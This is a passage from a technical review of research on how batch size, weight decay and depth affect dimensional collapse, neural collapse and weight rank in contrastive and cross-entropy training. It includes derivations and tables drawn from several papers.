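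Almpanakis and Kreshuk also measured the geometry of the representations, using effective rank and related quantities. IConE's representations used many directions at every batch size, while those of the other methods used fewer as the batch shrank. On the three-dimensional scans, Almpanakis and Kreshuk describe the other methods as almost completely collapsed at the smallest batch sizes. They rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before computing these measures, so a weak coordinate counts as much as a strong one. The values therefore can't be compared with the effective ranks of SimCLR on CIFAR-100, but the comparison between methods is fair.

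This is good evidence that a small batch does not by itself cause dimensional collapse. IConE's success does not seem to depend on its particular penalty, which would have weakened the evidence because SimCLR and IConE use quite different losses. Almpanakis and Kreshuk report that accuracy stayed within about one or two points of the original version when they applied VICReg's variance and correlation penalties to the table. With small batches, then, the same kind of penalty fails when applied to the batch but works when applied to the whole data set. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because IConE also ties each image to a lasting target, which may stabilize training in other ways.

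Without labels, IConE pushes apart all images, including those of the same class, whereas neural collapse would put each class on one point, so high rank here does not indicate neural collapse. A version that uses labels and keeps one vector per class comes closer to it. With batches of 4 on the flat images, this version reached an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy and 74.1% for supervised contrastive training. Almpanakis and Kreshuk suggest that cross-entropy needs long training to reach neural collapse, while their method separates the classes directly. They report only accuracy for this version, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

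The penalty would not guarantee a simplex arrangement, because it is zero whenever all class vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. Ten classes could meet this condition with five pairs of opposite vectors in only five dimensions, which would be a dimensional collapse of the class means. Vectors that start in random directions are more likely to end near right angles, and exact right angles would give a simplex arrangement after centring. Computing the class means of these networks would show which arrangement they reach.

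Repelling every pair also takes a lot of memory. With 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-100, and batches of 4, the original version would need 158 gigabytes. The version with VICReg's penalties would need 1.3 gigabytes, so a test at the scale of Jiang and colleagues' experiments is feasible.

Other recent methods keep an explicit penalty against collapse but compute it from the batch. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that reducing the batch from 512 to 128 lowered accuracy less with such a penalty than with a contrastive loss alone. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trains on images and text without negatives and describes the method as largely insensitive to batch size. It also reports that effective rank rises steadily during training. However, VICReg fails in batches of 4, which suggests that very small batches would still be a problem, because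 a handful of images gives a poor estimate of how representations vary in hundreds of directions.

### Where larger batches stop helping

If larger batches help because they provide more comparisons, the benefit should level off once there are enough. Recent image–text experiments show such a plateau, but the batch size at which it appears varies widely between experiments.

The clearest case is *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026), which trained on 60,000 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. Many reports describe the same findings, so the ordinary loss treats many suitable reports as negatives. With a sentence-level correction to the target, the main score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) rose from 71.1 at a batch size of 16 to 77.0 at 512, then fell slightly to 76.0 at 1,024 and 75.7 at 2,048. Two coarser corrections did not train reliably at 1,024.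 The usual advice in this field to avoid large batches may therefore reflect false negatives more than batch size. *Towards Text-Mask Consistency in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from increasing the batch size from 256 to 512.

On broader data, increasing the batch size keeps helping up to larger sizes. *ABC* (2025) compared batches of 128 and 512 queries, with eight candidates per query, and gave the smaller batch four times as many updates so that both runs saw the same number of examples. The larger batch raised accuracy from 92.5% to 95.0% on data similar to the training set and from 73.8% to 84.0% on an unfamiliar data set, a difference that a shortage of updates cannot explain. *Context-Adaptive Multi-Prompt Embedding with Large Language Models for Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) still found improvement at a batch size of 16,384.

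A plateau may also come from the training schedule. *LLaVE* (2025) found that gains stopped at larger batches in one-epoch training, and attributed this to the short schedule, in which a larger batch means fewer updates. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) reported a decline at batches of about a million and named its fixed learning rate as a possible cause. The effect of batch size also depends on the task. In *β-CLIP* (2025), larger batches made it harder to match fine image details to text, but matching whole images to long descriptions stayed fairly stable.

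All of these results concern accuracy or retrieval. Only *LLaVE* also compared the distribution of similarities, and it found little difference between batch sizes, even where performance improved. Performance can therefore improve with larger batches without a visible change in how the representations are spread.

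## Classifiers trained with cross-entropy: batch size and the rank of the weights

Cross-entropy compares each image with stored vectors, as IConE does, but it stores one per class instead of one per image. On CIFAR-100, it pulls each image towards the vector of its own class and pushes it away from the other 99, even in a batch of 32. A small batch therefore doesn't deprive an image of comparisons with its own class or with other classes, as it can in contrastive training. Batch size still affects training through gradient noise, the number of updates and the effect of weight decay.

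### What the batch contributes to the gradient

Write w_c for the stored vector of class c and p_c for the probability that the network assigns to that class. For an image of class y with representation h, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

Σ_c p_c w_c − w_y

An update moves the representation towards w_y, the vector of the correct class, and away from every other class vector in proportion to that class's probability. The wrong classes most similar to the correct one have the highest probabilities, so their vectors repel the representation most strongly. The maple vector repels an image of an oak at every update, whereas most contrastive batches of 32 contain no maples. The oak vector attracts all images of oaks, so it pulls them together even when a batch contains only one.

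The cross-entropy loss of a batch is the average of a separate loss for each image, so the gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the full training set, whatever the batch size. Cross-entropy does not have the gradient bias of InfoNCE because the sum in its logarithm runs over all the classes, including those absent from the batch.

Noise also behaves differently near the optimum. At neural collapse, the class vectors sum to zero and all wrong classes have the same probability, so the gradient above points along w_y and can lengthen the representation but not turn it, whatever else is in the batch. An uneven batch pushes the class vectors sideways, but in proportion to the probability of the wrong classes, which falls as the network becomes more confident. In *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 ended with average scores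 that imply a total probability of about 5% for the 99 wrong classes. With the contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues, the corresponding push from negatives at neural collapse is 27%, and it cannot fade because the length of a representation is limited to one.

Batch normalisation is an exception to all this, but it seems to help overall. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2023) reports that, in most experiments, measures of neural collapse moved steadily towards collapse as the loss fell in networks with batch normalisation, but barely changed in networks without it. Those experiments compared networks with and without batch normalisation, so they don't show how well it works when its averages come from only 16 or 32 images.

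The number of updates matters mainly through weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each update. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The predicted probabilities for an image add up to one, so the image's loss gradients for the class vectors add up to zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can therefore change the sum of the class vectors only through weight decay. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that the sum shrinks exponentially to zero, as it must for the class vectors to form a simplex arrangement.

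The cancellation holds for any batch, so batch size affects the sum only through the number of updates. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, a constant learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum shrinks to about 4% of its starting length with batches of 16, 68% with batches of 128 and 98% with batches of 2,048. If the learning rate is instead scaled in proportion to the batch size, keeping it at 0.01 for batches of 128, the sum shrinks to about 68% for all three batch sizes.

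### A bound on the rank of the weights

The best-developed theory of how batch size affects classifiers trained with cross-entropy concerns weight rank, the number of directions in which a layer's weight matrix has a non-negligible effect. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) proved, without assumptions about the data, that this rank has an upper bound proportional to the batch size.

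1. A fully connected layer multiplies its input u by a matrix W. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a column vector times uᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of uᵀ, so its rank is at most 1. A convolutional layer applies the same matrix to m patches of the image, so its gradient has rank at most m.
2. A batch of B examples gives an average of B such gradients, with rank at most mB.
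3. Let μ be the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Each update multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ and adds a matrix of rank at most mB.
4. The current weights therefore equal (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ times the weights of n updates ago, plus a matrix of rank at most mBn.
5. Once the size of W has settled, the old part makes up no more than a fraction ε of it if n is about log(2/ε)/(2μλ).

Late in training, W is thus within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

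m·B·log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

For a fully connected layer, this bound is the number of recent examples that still have a noticeable influence on the weights. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all reduce it. Without weight decay, old updates never fade, so the bound is infinite.

Galanti and colleagues tested the bound on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of width 10,000, trained on CIFAR-10 with μ = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and a batch size of 6. The table gives the formula's values for those settings and for a more common batch size.

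| Allowed distance ε | Updates that still count | Rank bound, batches of 6 | Rank bound, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,186 | 7,100 | 152,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,872 | 11,200 | 240,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,311 | 19,900 | 424,000 |

No matrix in this network can have a rank above 10,000, so only the value of 7,100 is informative, and it allows a rather large distance of 30%. It is also informative for only one of the three matrices, because the first layer receives 3,072 numbers per image and the last has ten outputs, which limits their ranks to 3,072 and 10.

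The bound is far looser for convolutional networks. A layer that covers 32 × 32 positions has m = 1,024, which raises the 7,100 to about 7.3 million, while no weight matrix in a ResNet-18 can have a rank above 512. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is generally loose, and emphasise that it does not grow with the width or depth of the network. Since it is only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that smaller batches will lower the rank, and is more useful as a reason to look for such an effect.

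Batch size and learning rate also appear in the formula only as the ratio B/μ, so the bound stays the same if the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size, as it often does in practice.

### Rank and accuracy on CIFAR-10

The effect appears in experiments. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, using SGD without momentum and cutting the learning rate at epochs 60, 100 and 200. They measured the rank of each weight matrix by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest, then averaged the ranks over the layers. At three combinations of learning rate and weight decay, smaller batches gave lower average ranks. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also lowered the rank. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank.

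The same tendencies appeared in fully connected networks, in the convolutional network VGG-16 and in a small vision transformer. In each layer, the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the size of each group generally did not depend on batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. How much the rank appears to fall therefore depends partly on the threshold, which was 0.001 for the ResNet-18 and 0.04 for VGG-16.

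Because the learning rate stayed fixed, smaller batches gave noisier gradients, more updates per epoch and therefore more weight decay per epoch. In the runs without weight decay, gradient noise still varied with batch size but the rank hardly changed, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the rank differences in the other runs.

The extra decay could be a simple explanation. A network starts from random weights, which have full rank, and only weight decay removes them. One of the three settings used μ = 0.005 and λ = 0.006. If each cut divides the learning rate by ten, the share of the initial weights that survives all 500 epochs is about 22% with batches of 128, 0.2% with batches of 32 and 0.0005% with batches of 16. The rank count includes every singular value above 0.1% of the largest, so in the runs with larger batches it could easily include what remains of the initial weights. Nearly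 all of this decay happens before the first cut in the learning rate. After the last cut, even with batches of 8, decay would shrink the existing weights by only about a tenth over the remaining 300 epochs.

Scaling the learning rate with the batch size would test this explanation. Every run would then have nearly the same decay per epoch, and the differences in rank should mostly disappear.

All the runs fitted the training data perfectly, but test accuracy rose steadily as the batches shrank. Galanti and colleagues suggest that lower rank contributes to this improvement, but they call its effect on generalisation marginal and think good generalisation probably doesn't require low rank. The experiment also doesn't rule out a direct benefit from noise, which earlier researchers had proposed to explain why small batches generalise better.

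### How low rank relates to neural collapse

Neural collapse requires low rank up to a point, although low rank resembles dimensional collapse. Under neural collapse with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the matrix of class vectors has rank 9, with nine equal singular values. Pressure towards low rank conflicts with neural collapse only if it confines the class means to fewer than nine dimensions.

The rank of the weights is also only loosely related to the number of dimensions the representations span. A layer of rank 5 cannot produce outputs that span more than five dimensions, but a ReLU after it can make them span more. We therefore can't tell from the average rank over all layers, which Galanti and colleagues plot, whether the class means have come to span fewer dimensions.

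Results on regression suggest that the pressure toward low rank may stop before it removes useful dimensions. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) studied networks that predict numbers instead of classes. In the upper layers, the representations came to occupy about as many dimensions as the target had. When several target values were strongly correlated, the networks learned the smaller number of dimensions that those values occupied. Rangamani and Unal report that weight decay was necessary for this, so in their networks it removed surplus directions and kept the useful ones. It is an open question whether weight decay also does this in a classifier with 100 classes and very small batches.

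### Arrangements with fewer directions than neural collapse

In theory, training a deep network can favor arrangements with fewer than C − 1 directions, which gives some reason for concern. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a free-vector model in which the representations pass through L weight matrices with no ReLU in between. They used cross-entropy without weight decay and trained with gradient flow, which is the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size approaches zero. They proved that neural collapse is not the best arrangement if L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or if L is at least 3 and there are at least four classes. It is still a local optimum, so training can still end there.

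Multiplying matrices together reduces the norm less when their rank is low. Suppose every matrix, including the matrix of representations, has a norm of one and r equal singular values. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and the product of all L + 1 matrices has a norm of r^(−L/2). With ten classes, neural collapse has r = 9, so each additional layer divides the size of the scores by 3. An arrangement in a plane has r = 2, so each additional layer divides the size by only about 1.41.

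Larger scores can make up for poorer angles. The next table gives the margin for ten classes with one image each. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of a wrong class. The cross-polytope places the classes in five opposite pairs along perpendicular axes.

| Weight matrices L | Simplex, 9 directions | Cross-polytope, 5 directions | Circle, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
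| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0089 | 0.0068 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

The simplex has the largest margin with one matrix, the cross-polytope with two or four, and the circle with six. Garrod and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite depth and under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement spaces the classes evenly around a circle. In their simulations with ten classes, the effective rank of the scores fell as they added layers. Such arrangements are dimensional collapse under Jiang and colleagues' definition.

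Batch size plays no part in this result, since gradient flow uses all the data at every moment. A classifier can therefore lose directions through depth alone. The early dynamics resemble the implicit regularisation that Jing and colleagues described for contrastive training, in that larger singular values grow faster than smaller ones. Width has the opposite effect to depth. With random initial weights, a sufficiently wide network moves towards neural collapse at first, which may explain why low-rank arrangements are rare in practice. Garrod and colleagues also suspect that these arrangements generalise worse, because they gain confidence but have less angular separation between classes.

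With a single weight matrix there is no such competition. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that gradient flow on cross-entropy always converges to neural collapse from a special family of starting points. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so a run with an unlucky start can stay near a different arrangement for an arbitrarily long time. With eight or more classes, some measures of distance from neural collapse can also rise before they fall. A run that stops after a fixed number of updates may therefore look as if it will not reach neural collapse, even though it eventually would. For a fixed number of epochs, this risk is greater with large batches because they give fewer updates.

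Small batches combined with strong weight decay favour low-rank weights, and so does having many layers. Together they might make the class means span fewer than C − 1 directions. The experiments of Galanti and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are a weak test of this, because ten classes need only nine directions. CIFAR-100 would be a better test, because its 100 classes need 99.

### More classes than dimensions

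Language models cannot form the simplex arrangement because they have far more tokens than dimensions. A language model classifies each position in a text by the token that comes next, usually with cross-entropy, so each token is a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 different tokens. A simplex arrangement would need 29,232 dimensions, but the representations had between 64 and 1,024.

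The class means can still spread out as evenly as the space allows. For 29,233 unit vectors, the root-mean-square inner product is at least 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024. Wu and Papyan found that the class means spread more evenly in larger models and with longer training, and that the representations for each token became more compact relative to the distances between tokens. The class vectors did not line up with the class means, though the misalignment became more uniform across tokens.

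Language modelling also violates the other usual conditions for neural collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can precede different tokens, and training stops after at most ten epochs. Even so, models closer to an idealised collapse tended to predict new text better. This correlation persisted among models that differed only in their random seeds.

Stored class vectors have the greatest advantage in this setting because every prediction involves all 29,233 tokens, including rare ones that almost never occur in a batch. Rare tokens are still at a disadvantage, because examples of their own class seldom pull on their vectors. Wu and Papyan varied width, depth, training length and weight decay, but not batch size.

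### Measurements at different batch sizes

No published study seems to have varied batch size and tracked the standard measures of neural collapse in classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Papyan and colleagues used one batch size for ImageNet and another for their remaining data sets, so their results on 480 networks don't separate the effect of batch size from that of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained 3,888 networks with different optimisers, learning rates, momentum and weight decay, but all with batches of 128.

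The results of Zhao and colleagues show that such a study would also have to control weight decay and momentum. Networks without weight decay stayed far from neural collapse. Higher momentum brought networks closer to it, even when the training loss ended up almost the same. The form of weight decay mattered too. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. With AdamW, the class vectors neither summed to zero nor aligned well with the class means.

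That finding concerns the class vectors more than the representations. In the best-aligned AdamW run, the representations of each class were as tightly clustered, and the class means as close to a simplex arrangement, as in the best runs with any other optimiser. Contrastive training has no class vectors, and by the definition of neural collapse used there, this network was as close to collapse as the others.

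Two papers report better results with AdamW than with SGD. In *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, networks trained on CIFAR-100 approached neural collapse within 100 epochs with AdamW but not with SGD. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) reports the same pattern. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the 2025 experiments penalised large representations as well as large weights. An optimiser's own weight decay can't act on representations, so the penalty must have been part of the loss, which makes it resemble the decay in Adam.

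In the SGD runs on CIFAR-100, which used batches of 128, cross-entropy compared every image with all 100 class vectors. A ResNet-18 still fell short of neural collapse, although it classified 99.95% of the training images correctly. Having many classes can therefore make neural collapse hard to reach even when every class is included in the comparisons. This makes it less certain that missing classes caused the contrastive failure at a batch size of 32.

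The closest to a direct test is a smaller experiment in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, which trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes) at eight batch sizes from 16 to 2,048. Each run used 100 epochs and a learning rate proportional to the batch size. The paper reports the networks' scores for the right and wrong classes. At neural collapse, every image has the same score for its own class, so the spread of these scores indicates how far a network is from collapse. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for six of the batch sizes.

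| Batch size | SGD | AdamW | Calculated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.72 ± 0.33 | 6.55 ± 0.01 | 6.58 |
| 32 | 6.34 ± 0.24 | 6.26 ± 0.01 | 6.26 |
| 128 | 5.64 ± 0.14 | 5.63 ± 0.01 | 5.63 |
| 512 | 4.98 ± 0.27 | 5.00 ± 0.02 | 4.99 |
| 1,024 | 4.66 ± 1.39 | 4.66 ± 0.06 | 4.67 |
| 2,048 | 3.58 ± 2.68 | 4.32 ± 0.37 | 4.34 |

The last column comes from a calculation in the free-vector model with a final ReLU, which puts the classes at right angles to each other. The calculation assumes that the loss averages cross-entropy over the batch but sums the penalty on the representations, so the penalty grows with the batch and the best score falls. The close match with AdamW suggests that nearly all of the fall in the average scores is a side effect of summing the penalty rather than averaging it. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) avoids this dependence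 by dividing the penalty by the number of examples.

The spread is more informative. With AdamW, it was tiny for all batch sizes up to 512 and clearly larger at 2,048. With SGD, it was smallest at 128, about twice as large at 16, and very large at 1,024 and above. So the smallest batches came close to neural collapse and the largest did not. This is the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues observed in contrastive training with batches of 512, 64 and 32.

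The largest batches may have failed because too few updates or too high a learning rate kept the network from converging, rather than because of the batch size itself. A run with batches of 2,048 made about 3,000 updates, compared with 375,000 for batches of 16, and its learning rate was 128 times as high. Gradient noise could explain the moderate spread with SGD at a batch size of 16.

MNIST is also an easy data set, and even a batch of 16 contains about eight of its ten classes. Tirer and colleagues point out that real networks never collapse exactly, and that how close they get depends on the difficulty of the data, the architecture and the training settings. Batch size could therefore matter more on a harder data set such as CIFAR-100. One could test this by training classifiers on CIFAR-100 at batch sizes of 32, 64 and 512 with the same number of updates, then repeating the runs with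 the learning rate scaled to the batch size.
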